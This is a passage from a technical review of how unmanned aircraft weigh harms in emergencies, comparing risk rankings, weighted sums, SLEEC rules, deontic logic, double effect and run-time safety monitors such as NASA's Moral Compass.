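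The risk scores have another problem. A pedestrian and a vehicle both score 4, so the program counts landing on a person as no worse than landing on an empty parked car. Ethan at least distinguishes between people and property. The scores are ranks, but the program multiplies them by a weight and adds them to a distance, as if hitting a pedestrian were exactly four times as bad as hitting a bush. A numerical method weighs the size of a harm only if someone has supplied numbers that measure it.

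### The cost of an alert in ACAS X

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems designed to succeed TCAS II, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The family includes ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft and ACAS sXu for small ones.

The designers assign a high penalty to a near mid-air collision and much lower penalties to an alert and to later changes of advice, such as switching from "climb" to "descend". A computer then uses a model of how encounters can develop to calculate, for each combination of positions and speeds, which advice has the lowest expected penalty over the rest of the encounter. The aircraft carries the results as a table and looks up the advice during flight.

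Suppose the designers assign a penalty of 1 to a collision and 0.01 to an alert (these numbers are invented). In one encounter, an immediate alert would cut the chance of a collision from 3% to 0.5%. That lowers the expected collision penalty by 0.025, which is more than the penalty for alerting, so the system alerts. In another, an immediate alert would cut the chance from 0.6% to 0.1%. That lowers the expected collision penalty by only 0.005, so the system waits and may alert later. If the designers raised the penalty for an alert to 0.03, the system would wait in both encounters.

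A low penalty for alerting therefore produces more alerts, including many in encounters where the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. Pilots who receive too many needless alerts may stop trusting them, and an unnecessary climb can bring the aircraft closer to a third. If an unmanned aircraft responds automatically, every needless alert causes a needless manoeuvre.

Designers can adjust the weights given to collisions and alerts by simulating many encounters and counting the collisions and needless alerts. The final weights are those that gave acceptable results in simulation, so they don't have to reflect a belief that a collision is exactly a hundred times as bad as an alert. Because they were tested this way, they are easier to defend than weights someone has simply chosen, provided that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

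In the head-on encounter, looking ahead has an advantage over Ethan's method of assessing each plan separately. A table calculated as in ACAS X already includes the chance that the intruder won't cooperate, if its designers included that possibility in the model. But its penalties are for collisions and alerts, so it can't be used as it stands to choose between a field and a road.

### A walker and a power line

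An unmanned aircraft that has to come down in one of two fields illustrates the difference between ranking and weighing. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a walker in the first field and will certainly damage a power line in the second.

Ethan's low-fuel policy ranks a collision with people (5) as worse than damage to critical infrastructure (4). An aircraft with this policy would always hit a power line to avoid a walker, even if the chance of hitting the walker were one in a billion.

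For the weighted sum, let W be the cost of hitting a person and L the cost of damaging a power line. The expected cost of the first field is W ÷ 10,000, and the cost of the second is L. The aircraft spares the walker only if:

> W > 10,000 × L

The aircraft hits the power line, as Ethan would, only if its designers set the harm to the walker (W) at more than 10,000 times the harm to the line (L). For example, it hits the line if W is a million times L, but accepts the risk to the walker if W is only 1,000 times L.

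Many people would agree with the ranking's answer in this case but find it absurd if the risk to a person were one in a billion, because we accept much larger risks to strangers whenever we drive to the shops. Damage to the line might also cut power to someone's breathing equipment. The weighted sum can include this as another risk to a person. Ethan can include it only if the planner adds a label for it, and the two fields might then tie.

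However, the ranking still depends on a number, because someone has to decide how likely a collision must be before the planner labels a field "may hit people". If the planner ignores chances below 1 in 1,000, the first field gets no such label, and Ethan lands beside the walker. An authority that reviewed only the ranking would miss this threshold, although it determines the aircraft's choice.

### Who bears the risk when drones avoid crowds

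Both the formula and the landing planners favour places with few people. This lowers the expected number of deaths, but it moves the risk onto whoever lives or walks there.

*A Simulation Study of Risk-Aware Path Planning in Mitigating the Third-Party Risk* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) simulated a parcel service in Delft, in the Netherlands, with drones flying from one hub to 71 destinations in an area with about 130,000 inhabitants. The route planner minimised a weighted sum of the route's length and the population below it, and the team varied the weights. Routes that took account of population could reduce total deaths, but they caused a critical increase in risk for people living in the areas that the planner favoured for flights.

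The increase comes from repeated flights. Suppose, with invented figures, that each flight over a house has a 1 in 100 billion chance of killing an unprotected person there. If 200,000 flights a year take that route, the annual chance is 2 in a million. He and his colleagues use a limit of 1 in a million per year for a person at any one location, so this route would carry twice the allowed risk even though each flight is extremely safe.

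SORA's target is a rate per flight hour, so it doesn't limit how much of that risk falls on one street. Blom and Jiang (2021), in *Safety risk posed to persons on the ground by commercial UAS-based services*, ask what level of risk is acceptable for people who get no direct benefit from the flights. Lack of consent makes the question harder. Airline passengers accept a risk when they board, but *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones* notes that people on the ground usually get no such opportunity.

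A defender of the weighted sum can reply that someone has to be under the route, and that moving it over a busier area would probably kill more people. This reply is strong when the two routes differ greatly in population, but much weaker when the planner sends every flight over the same farmhouse to reduce total expected harm very slightly. An annual limit for each location would prevent this by forcing the operator to spread the flights, though the total would be slightly higher.

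The objection is weaker for emergency landings than for daily routes, because emergency landings are rare and the same field is unlikely to receive many of them. But a planner shared by a company's whole fleet may send every failing drone near a town to the same quiet allotments.

### Pricing property against life

A weighted sum also needs a common unit for deaths and damage. *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) combines separate cost models for deaths, property damage and societal impact in one assessment. Some people object on principle that no amount of property damage can outweigh a person's life. An operator also has an incentive to set a low value on a life and a high value on its own aircraft.

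The usual reply is that every method implies a price for a life. Ethan's ranking puts a life above any amount of property, so an aircraft following it would black out a town to avoid a negligible risk to one walker. Writing the price down at least lets other people see the trade-off and dispute it.

That addresses the complaint about having prices, but not the one about who sets them, because the walker never agreed to the operator's figure. If a program uses such a figure, it would be better for a public authority to set it after consultation, and to set the same one for every operator.

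### Errors in population data

Population maps can be systematically wrong because many rely on census data, which record where people live. EASA warns in its guidance that such maps typically show commercial, recreational and industrial areas as unpopulated, even if many people are there for part of the day.

Map errors are more dangerous when a program searches for the emptiest place, because it tends to choose sites where the map most underestimates the number of people. If the map shows 200 sites and wrongly marks one crowded park as empty, the program is much more likely to choose the park than if it picked a site at random.

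Operators can reduce the problem with better data. SORA lets them propose corrections based on satellite images, site visits or local knowledge, and the Seoul study used estimates of where people actually are at different times. A camera can provide a final check, as long as the aircraft still has enough power to go elsewhere if the camera shows a crowd. Designers can also program the aircraft to treat places with missing or outdated data as populated.

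Ranking has the same problem. Ethan doesn't need a count of whether a park contains 20 people or 200, but if the map is its only source and shows nobody there, it will choose the crowded park too.

### A hard limit and a weighted sum together

A designer can combine a limit that protects people with a weighted sum. The program first rejects every site where the chance of hitting someone is above the limit, then picks the site with the lowest weighted sum from the rest. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the walker's field would stay available, and the program would use the weights to choose between it and the power line. If the chance of hitting the walker were 1 in 100, the program would reject the field no matter how valuable the power line was.

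Planners already use limits this way before flight. The Seoul study marked airspace as restricted where the calculated risk exceeded 1 in 10 million. Applied to the choice of a landing site, a limit on the risk to people answers much of the objection to pricing lives, because property can affect the decision only when that risk is already low.

However, the limit would make the program reject a site with a chance of 1 in 999 and accept one with a chance of 1 in 1,001, even though estimates of the chance of death alone can differ by a factor of ten. If the designers calculated the chance cautiously, so that the true risk was probably lower than the estimate, the program would reject some sites that were safe enough.

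The program might also reject every site. De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues criticise planners that divide the ground into safe and unsafe, because this hides differences between sites that matter when none is free of risk. The program therefore needs an instruction for that case, such as choosing the site with the lowest chance of hitting anyone and ignoring property.

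## Writing ethical requirements as duties, exceptions and permissible side effects

A ranking or a weighted sum finds the least bad outcome, but lawyers and pilots often state requirements for an aircraft in other ways. They may set a duty with a deadline and an exception, such as returning to base within a minute of a battery warning unless there is a fire to fight. They may add a duty that applies once the aircraft has breached another. Many people also think it matters whether a harm is a side effect of saving someone or the means of saving them.

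### Rules with deadlines and exceptions

SLEEC rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, describe how philosophers, lawyers and experts in the field write them. These specialists choose general principles and list what the machine can do. They then draft a rule, look for conflicts between it and the machine's capabilities, and revise it until none remain. According to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), a compliant agent is infeasible if they never reach a stable combination of rules and capabilities. A drone operator would then have to change the aircraft or give up the task.

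At the University of York, Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, built a language for such rules and tools to check them. A full rule has roughly this form:

> when *trigger* then *response* within *time* otherwise *fallback*, unless *condition* then *another response*

The trigger is an event, such as a battery warning, sometimes combined with a measurement, such as the air temperature. The fallback applies if the response does not happen in time.

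This form could add the deadline missing from the Liverpool team's head-on formula: "when an intruder appears then turn right within 5 seconds otherwise turn left". The fallback applies only if the aircraft has not turned right in time. If the aircraft turns right and the intruder keeps coming, the aircraft has already satisfied the rule, so that case needs another rule.

The York team's main example is a firefighting drone that looks for a fire at a warehouse, reports its position to an operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. Lawyers and ethicists helped to identify the rules, which include:

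- **Rule 2:** when the camera starts and a person is nearby, sound the alarm within 2 seconds.
- **Rule 3:** when the alarm sounds, do not go home within 5 minutes.
- **Rule A:** when the battery is critical and the temperature is below 25°C, go home within 1 minute.

Under Rule 2, the drone warns people that it is filming them. Rule 3 keeps a noisy drone away from the people at its base. When there is no sign of fire, Rule A saves the drone for later use.

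To find conflicts, the tool turns each rule into a model of the event sequences it allows. A model checker then runs two rules together and looks for a point where they allow no further events. It found one for Rules 3 and A. The battery becomes critical at 20°C, and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, Rule A requires the drone to go home and Rule 3 forbids it. Each rule is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer could easily approve both. The tool only reports the conflict, and people have to resolve it, for instance by adding a low-battery exception to Rule 3.

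Some conflicts never reach a deadline. The team wrote two critical-battery rules with the same exceptions but different responses. When a person is nearby and the temperature is 33°C, one rule requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound the alarm. In the York language, a rule that includes both responses blocks the one it does not currently require. Time can pass, but the drone may do neither, so the tool needs a separate check.

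The tool also finds redundant rules. An earlier version of Rule 2, which had no deadline, is redundant because any drone that obeys Rule 2 obeys that version too. Finally, the team checked a simple design for the drone's software. It satisfied Rule 2 but broke Rule 3, because the drone could sound the alarm, receive a battery warning and fly straight home.

The York tool compares rules two at a time, which keeps each check small. The team expects an agent to have tens of rules, not hundreds. However, three rules can conflict even if every pair is compatible. Suppose a drone with a critical battery must go home within a minute or, failing that, land within the next minute. Rule 3 forbids going home after an alarm, and another rule forbids landing while people are gathered below. The drone can obey any two of these rules, but it can't obey all three if the alarm has sounded and people have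 gathered.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that checks each rule against the whole set for conflicts and redundancies. It also checks whether the set is too restrictive, preventing something the aircraft ought to do, or insufficient, still allowing something undesirable. For these last two checks, someone must first describe the desirable or undesirable behaviour.

### Two readings of "unless"

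A rule with two exceptions can be ambiguous even when every word is clear. Under another of the York team's rules, the drone should sound the alarm when the camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it should go home, unless the temperature is above 35°C. When the last exception applies, no response is required, because such heat suggests a fire, which the drone should keep filming.

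De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, took over this rule and wrote it in a different formal language. Their program does not always give the same answer as the York definition:

| Situation when the camera starts | York definition | De Sanctis and colleagues' program |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby, 35°C or less | sound the alarm | sound the alarm |
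| Person nearby, 35°C or less | go home | go home |
| Nobody nearby, above 35°C | no response | sound the alarm |
| Person nearby, above 35°C | no response | no response |

In the York definition, the last exception overrides everything before it. De Sanctis and colleagues instead follow Troquard and colleagues, who treat each exception as an exception to the one before. On that reading, the temperature matters only if a person is nearby.

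Troquard and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the brackets could go elsewhere. In their example, someone asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. Both placements of the brackets give the same result here, because the last response is the same as the first.

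The difference could be dangerous in an emergency landing. A designer might write the rule "when fuel is low then land in the field, unless there are people in the field then land on the road, unless there is a car on the road then land beside the power lines". Suppose the field is empty and there is a car on the road. On Troquard and colleagues' reading, the aircraft lands in the field. On the York reading, the car triggers the last exception and the aircraft lands beside the power lines.

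A lawyer who approved the English sentence would probably expect the first result. It is safest to show the specialists a table of every combination, as above, and ask them to approve both the table and the sentence.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also objects that some earlier translations treated "unless" as a plain "or", which leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. Troquard and colleagues show that working out what a set of rules requires is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the time needed can grow very quickly as rules are added. This may not matter with a few dozen short rules, but a designer should measure the delay before relying on the answer in flight.

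### Obligation, permission and duties after a breach

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It adds three operators to ordinary logic:

- O p: p is obligatory.
- P p: p is permissible.
- F p: p is forbidden.

In standard deontic logic, an action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permissible if it is not forbidden.

In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) apply these labels to an unmanned aircraft taxiing to take-off, a case they adapted from the work on Ethan. The aircraft can move forward, turn left or right, or stop, and vehicles and buildings may be in its way. Moving forward is permissible. Entering take-off mode is obligatory if there is no obstacle, and turning right at a certain distance is forbidden if an obstacle is there.

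Ghosh and Smith's program begins with a model in which every situation can lead to every other. It then removes each step that involves a forbidden action and adds a loop that leaves the aircraft where it is. A model checker tests the remaining paths, for example to find whether one of them eventually leads to take-off. Ghosh and Smith ran six such checks with 3 to 40 obstacles, and each took between about 41 and 116 milliseconds.

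Those times are encouraging, but the model contains little ethical reasoning. An "ethical" sequence of actions here is a path that avoids the obstacles, which a conventional route planner can find. The model cannot rank hitting a runway light as better than hitting a person. If every way forward is forbidden, the aircraft stays where it is, so the model, like Arkin's veto, is no help to an aircraft without brakes.

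A model with all forbidden steps removed contains no breaches, so it also cannot represent duties that arise once another duty has been broken, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. Aviation has many of them. An aircraft should keep to its clearance, but if it deviates, it should notify air traffic control. It should not come down among people, but if it is about to, it should warn them and stop its propellers.

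They are also hard to write in standard deontic logic. Let k mean that the aircraft keeps to its clearance and n that it notifies the controller of a departure. Four plausible statements are:

> O k  
> O (k → ¬n)  
> ¬k → O n  
> ¬k

The aircraft ought to keep to its clearance. It ought to be that if the aircraft keeps to its clearance, it does not report a departure. If it does not keep to its clearance, it ought to report the departure. It has not kept to its clearance.

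The first two statements imply that the aircraft ought not to notify the controller, and the last two imply that it ought to. Yet a pilot would see no contradiction, because the duty to notify is meant for cases where the aircraft has already broken the first duty. One remedy is to specify when each duty applies, so that the duty to keep to the clearance applies before the aircraft deviates from it and the duty to notify applies afterwards.

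SLEEC rules can express a simple version of this with "otherwise". One York rule requires the firefighting drone to sound the alarm within two seconds or, if it can't, to go home. If the loudspeaker is broken, for example, the drone should leave instead of filming people without warning them.

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (T.V. and Rao, 2025) combines deontic logic with time, but it specifies duties for AI systems as a whole and does not discuss aircraft. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) mentions a later paper by Ghosh and Smith that considers changing surroundings and several agents, again with an unmanned aircraft as the example.

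### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The principle of double effect allows an action with a harmful effect if the person neither intends the harm nor uses it to bring about the good. Dennis and Fisher's version gives each action and consequence a utility, a number that is positive if the thing is good and negative if it is bad. An action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

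1. The action itself has a utility of zero or more.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of zero or more.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
4. No consequence with a negative utility is the means to one with a positive utility.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

Under condition 4, one consequence counts as the means to another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. Dennis and Fisher's formulas for conditions 2 and 4 are slightly stricter than the conditions as worded, because an intended consequence with zero utility violates condition 2, and a harm that causes a neutral consequence violates condition 4.

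The smart home that failed to evacuate people from a fire in the dark could switch on the lights (−1), attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People would reach safety (+10) only if it attempted an evacuation with the lights on.

An evacuation with the lights on totals 9, which satisfies condition 5, but condition 4 forbids it because nobody would reach safety without the lights. Condition 5 excludes the other three options, because an evacuation without lights achieves nothing and totals zero, switching on the lights alone totals −1, and doing neither totals zero. No option is therefore permissible.

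Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4, but the simplified model they print has other problems. It lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of switching the lights on, so the −1 utility of "lights on" also breaks condition 2. The model does not list people's safety as an intended consequence of any action. If consequences without a stated utility count as zero, condition 3 would prevent an evacuation even in daylight.

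They now favour repairing the model by treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights then have a utility of 0 and the use of electricity has a utility of −1. Using electricity does not help anyone to see, so it is no longer the means to the rescue. The published model would still need to include people's safety as an intended consequence to satisfy condition 3.

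The same difficulty arises in emergency landings. Suppose a failing drone is drifting towards a crowd and can avoid it only by cutting its motors and crashing in an empty field. The designers give "the drone crashes" a utility of −1 and "the crowd is safe", the intended consequence, a utility of +10. The total is 9, but condition 4 forbids the crash because it is the means of keeping the drone away from the crowd.

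Hardly anyone would accept this result, since it stops the program from sacrificing the drone to spare people.

Dennis and Fisher's repair also works here. The designers assign a utility of zero to "the drone comes down in the field" and −1 to "the drone is damaged". The damage doesn't protect anyone, so condition 4 allows the crash.

The repair can also permit what the principle is supposed to forbid, because the result can depend on how the designers divide one event into two. For example, an aircraft without brakes might be able to steer into one member of staff and so stop before it reached ten others. If the designers give a negative utility to "the aircraft hits the person", condition 4 forbids the manoeuvre. If they give the collision zero and put the negative utility on "the person is injured", the manoeuvre passes, because the collision stops the aircraft and the injury does not.

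The principle works better when the harm is a side effect. If the aircraft turns away from ten people and towards a field where it may hit one person, the ten would be just as safe if the field were empty, so condition 4 allows the turn. Under condition 5, the turn is permissible only if the good outweighs the harm.

### A drone that may not sacrifice itself

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) independently reached a similar result. They wrote formal models of three ethical theories and compared the models' outputs on the same case. The utilitarian model compares the good and bad results of each decision. The deontological model classifies only the decision itself, as good, neutral or bad. Their version of double effect has three rules: the decision must not be bad in itself, harm must be neither the aim nor the means, and the harm must be proportionate to the good.

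They tested the models on a wartime thought experiment that also matters for civil drones. A drone is on a mission to protect a factory when a missile threatens civilians. It can put itself in the missile's path, which would destroy the drone and end its mission, or it can continue the mission and let the civilians come to harm.

| Decision | Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Deontological | Double effect |
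|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the civilians | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Continue the mission | unacceptable | acceptable | depends on how it judges proportion |

Double effect forbids the rescue because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Whether it permits the drone to continue depends on how proportionality is defined. If the harm has to be proportionate to at least one of the good results, the drone may continue, because protecting the factory is enough. If the harm has to be proportionate to every good result, the drone may not continue, because keeping it intact does not justify harm to people.

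Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether we should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. They conclude that no single ethical theory is enough and that a system should consider several. A human operator could then see where the theories conflict, but an aircraft acting alone would still need a way to choose between them.

### Conflicts, time and unforeseen cases

SLEEC specialists try to remove conflicts before the flight by writing exceptions. Drechsler and Plump prefer to leave the exceptions out. In their system, as in Ethan, each requirement has a priority and the program compares the violations. A lie that saves a life is acceptable without a written exception to the duty of truthfulness, because protecting life has a higher priority. This avoids nested "unless" clauses, but someone still has to set the priorities.

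If two actions are equally bad, Drechsler and Plump's program reports that it cannot decide between them. A person can then choose, or a secondary goal can break the tie. An aircraft with a minute of power left may not have time to ask a person, so it would need a secondary goal set in advance. An aircraft that used the doctrine of double effect would also need one, since the doctrine's test may forbid every option or permit several.

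SLEEC rules handle time best, because they can state deadlines in seconds. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) adds delays and an "unless–until" clause that temporarily suspends a rule. For example, a drone could ignore a noise restriction until it had left the area of a fire. Ghosh and Smith's questions concern the order of events and not how long they take, so "eventually takes off" could mean in an hour. Dennis and Fisher's test covers only the results of a single choice of action, so it can't compare landing now with flying on for two minutes to look for a better site.

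A SLEEC rule requires nothing unless its trigger occurs, so if something happens that nobody foresaw and no rule is triggered, the aircraft carries on with its mission. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) say that a care robot's ordinary program should deal with a patient's severe physical problems, outside the SLEEC rules. If drone designers did the same, the rules would govern filming and noise, but the hardest decisions about where to come down would be made outside them.

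Ghosh and Smith's method requires designers to identify only the forbidden actions, so the model permits any dangerous action they overlook. A program that applies double effect can assess a plan that nobody considered before the flight, but only if it can predict the plan's consequences and identify which of them cause the others. If the only open ground is a frozen lake, the program must account for the possibility that the ice may break. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent knows every effect of every decision with certainty, which is seldom true of an aircraft in an emergency.

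## Where the ethical module sits in the flight system

An ethical module is the part of the flight software that compares the harms the aircraft's options might cause. It depends on other parts of the aircraft for information, and its choice is useful only if the aircraft still has time to act on it.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a delivery drone flying at 25 metres per second and a light aircraft flying at 50 metres per second are approaching each other head-on (the figures are invented). The gap between them closes at 75 metres per second. If the drone's radar detects the aircraft at 1,500 metres, they will meet 20 seconds later.

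The radar may miss the aircraft at first or report a bird as one. To avoid false alarms, the software may wait for several consistent readings, and a three-second wait uses up 225 metres.

The software then turns the readings into beliefs, such as "there is an intruder ahead". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes this step for a rover in a nuclear waste store. One program processes the raw sensor data, and a rational agent interprets the result as logical statements. These beliefs can be false or out of date. If the drone updates its beliefs once a second, the intruder may be 75 metres closer than the agent believes.

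Next, the agent needs candidate plans, such as turning right, turning left or descending. The planner may leave out the best manoeuvre or take several seconds to find it.

To predict the outcome of each plan, the software needs a model of how the drone turns and a guess about what the other pilot will do. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) calls the difference between such models and the real world the "reality gap". The Liverpool team encountered this gap when their model overstated the distance between two aircraft.

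The ethical comparison is probably the quickest step, because it only orders a few plans. It can still go wrong if someone entered a rank or a threshold incorrectly. Finally, the flight controller carries out the choice, and the aircraft needs time to roll and change heading. If the earlier steps took eight seconds, 12 seconds and 900 metres remain.

### Reasoning inside the agent

Ethan compares harms within the program that selects the aircraft's plans. That program already has a record of which plans it has tried, so no second program has to reconstruct the situation.

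This arrangement also makes decisions easier to explain. Luckcuck and colleagues propose sending all of a robot's information through a "central executive", which contains the agent and a program that answers questions. If a rover goes to waypoint C instead of B, the operator can ask why, and the program can trace the change back to a belief about an obstacle and the sensor reading behind it. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a particular place. The agent tests the instruction without moving the rover and reports what prevents it. An aviation authority could use the same method before a flight to find out why a drone would refuse to land in a certain field.

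The disadvantage is that if the agent fails, for example by freezing, nothing else on board compares the harms. Engineers who change an ordinary flight plan may also have to recheck the ethical part, because both belong to one program.

### A separate layer that simulates each option

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues put the comparison in a separate component called a consequence engine, described in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015). Before the robot acts, the engine simulates every available action and scores the result for the robot and for each person. Being safe scores 0, a collision 4 and falling into a hole 10. If all the actions are equally safe for people, the robot may choose any action that is safe. Otherwise, the engine passes on only the actions with the least bad result for people. A robot that normally has to avoid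 bumping into anyone will therefore bump into a person who is about to fall into a hole.

Winfield's team tested a version on small wheeled robots, with other robots playing the people. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot prevented the fall every time. When two did, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, who moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. A robot that keeps re-evaluating its options may switch from one person to the other and reach neither, which would be a serious fault in a drone facing two intruders.

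Like Arkin's veto, a layer that only filters can't help if every action it receives is bad. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore added a planner. Their ethical layer sits between the software that selects tasks, such as "go to location A", and the software that controls the motors. About once a second, it:

1. simulates each proposed task and measures how close it would bring the person and the robot to danger;
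2. asks the planner for new tasks if every proposed task would let the person come too close to danger;
3. simulates the new tasks and selects the best of them all;
4. records the measurements, the beliefs and the reason for the choice.

The team used Asimov's laws as a test policy, without recommending them. The person's safety comes first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. If two tasks both keep the person at least 1.5 metres from danger, the layer treats them as equally safe for the person and compares them on obedience. This stops a small change in a sensor reading from reversing the robot's choice.

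In one experiment, an ethical humanoid robot received an order to go to a dangerous object while another robot, playing a person, walked towards the same object. The humanoid at first ignored the order and intercepted the "person", then obeyed. It misjudged the travel times and approached from the side instead of waiting on the path, but frequent replanning made up for the error.

An aircraft would have much less room for such errors. Bremner and colleagues' robots walked at 2 and 4 centimetres per second, so the faster one covered 4 centimetres in the one second between decisions. In the head-on encounter, the gap closes by 75 metres in that time. The robots also relied on four external cameras, and the ethical robot started with the dangerous object already identified.

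The main advantage of a separate layer is that engineers can test it without testing the rest of the controller. But every extra option takes time to simulate, and a wrong assumption about the other pilot can make all the predictions inaccurate.

### An assured monitor and NASA's "moral compass"

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a complex program to fly the aircraft even though they can't show that the program will always behave safely. A simpler run-time monitor tracks the flight. If the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary, a switch transfers control to a recovery program, which might make the aircraft climb or turn back. The complex program can be a neural network, as long as the monitor, the switch and the recovery program are trustworthy.

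The standards organisation ASTM International set out this approach in F3269. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (ASTM, 2017), guides applicants in showing an aviation authority that such a system keeps the aircraft acceptably safe. The current version (ASTM, 2021) requires the run-time assurance components to meet a level of rigour set by a safety assessment. The complex function may be car-industry software or a product whose source code is unavailable. According to ASTM, developers can also upgrade the function after the initial certification with fewer changes to the approval.

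A monitor would suit an ethical module that is too complex to verify fully, because it could limit the damage from the module's bad choices. But the recovery manoeuvre can itself cause harm. A monitor that orders an immediate landing after every fault could bring a drone down in a crowd.

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) deals with several dangers at once. It grew out of an automatic system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* credits that earlier system with saving nine lives. The paper also reports that an ASTM working group formed to turn the EVAA concept into a standard after the FAA learned of NASA's work.

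The illustration in the 2017 standard has one safety monitor, while EVAA has several, including monitors for ground collisions, mid-air collisions and the edge of the permitted airspace. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one complex one, partly because simple monitors are easier to verify. But two monitors can issue opposite commands, such as to descend and to climb. NASA's "Moral Compass" arbitrates these conflicts.

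Each monitor sends the arbiter a requested manoeuvre and a label for the consequence it is meant to prevent. The arbiter selects the request labelled with the most serious consequence. A separate component then translates the manoeuvre into commands for an ordinary autopilot. According to Hook and Skoog, the Moral Compass and its "rules of behavior" determine when safety should come before the mission, and when protecting human life should come before protecting the aircraft.

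Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* labels loss of separation from another aircraft "behavioral", hitting the ground "loss of property" and hitting another aircraft "loss of life". So if an unmanned aircraft could avoid hitting a crewed one only by flying into the ground, the arbiter should select the ground impact. The "loss of property" label is accurate only if nobody is standing at the point of impact. NASA's later design also has a monitor for avoiding people.

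The Moral Compass resembles Ethan's ranking, but it ranks the dangers that the monitors have detected instead of ranking plans by the harm each might do. So the manoeuvre that avoids the worst danger could create another. In the first phase of the project, NASA deliberately left the monitors unconnected to see how they would interact. The diagram of the second phase adds a list of non-viable manoeuvres, which suggests that the arbiter could then reject some dangerous escape manoeuvres.

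The inputs can also be wrong. In EVAA, an integrity manager checks whether the components are healthy and their data are consistent. A second switch determines what to do when the data deteriorate, so the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency.

NASA began flight tests in May 2017. Skoog reports a flight in which the software resolved conflicts between following a route, staying out of a no-fly zone and avoiding a 600-foot obstacle. He doesn't give the number of runs or a failure rate, so the test shows that the arbiter can work but not how reliably. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) says the next project moved from flight tests to simulators because of the Covid-19 lockdown. That project has since ended, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Ends, Autonomy Research Ongoing*.

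### A monitor that alerts a person

A monitor can also leave the response to a human operator. *Rule-Based Verification of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sieber, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes one built around an ontology, a machine-readable description of the things in a field and how they relate. The ontology covers drone classes, missions, restricted zones and flight rules. One rule reports an error if a drone of European class C3 is above 120 metres.

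The monitor warns the operator but can't steer the drone. The operator can order the drone to return to a safe landing point, order it to land immediately or ignore the warning. In a simulated flight over Hamburg, the monitor reported that the drone was too low over a residential area, and the operator continued the mission. The monitor can also check a mission before take-off. It found one destination that a drone could not reach without breaking a rule, so the team removed that destination.

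In a real flight over a test field, the drone entered a zone that represented an outdoor swimming pool during opening hours. The operator ordered an immediate landing, but the drone flew further into the zone before the order took effect, and it landed there. At a real pool, it might have landed among the swimmers. The monitor detected that the drone had broken a rule but did not compare the harm of landing with the harm of flying on.

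Sieber and colleagues suggest warning the operator before the drone reaches a zone. With speed v, reaction time t, braking rate a and a safety margin m, their description gives a warning distance of:

> v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) + m

The assumed reaction time of 2–3 seconds is based on that of air traffic controllers. With a three-second reaction, a drone flying at 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 78 metres to stop, including a 10-metre margin. Delays in the radio link or the software would increase this distance.

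Sieber and colleagues' method can identify unsafe behaviour, but it treats its knowledge as incomplete, so the absence of a warning does not prove that the flight is safe.

### Whether the law or the ethics comes first

An ethical module can treat the rules of the air in three main ways.

If the rules act as a hard filter, the program discards every unlawful plan and compares only the rest. A basic run-time monitor has a similar effect if its boundary is a legal limit, because it turns the aircraft back regardless of why the aircraft was about to cross it.

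A program that treats rules as one concern among others can immediately break a rule to prevent something worse. The consequence engine does this when it lets the robot bump into a person to prevent a fall. The Moral Compass can also do this, because it can rank a threat to life above a request to stay out of a no-fly zone.

When ethical reasoning comes after lawful plans, as in Ethan, the program compares harms only as a last resort. The system built by Bremner and colleagues also calls its planner only when the ordinary tasks are unacceptable, but it checks this by simulating the tasks instead of trying them first.

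With Sieber and colleagues' monitor, the operator decides each time whether to put up with a breach.

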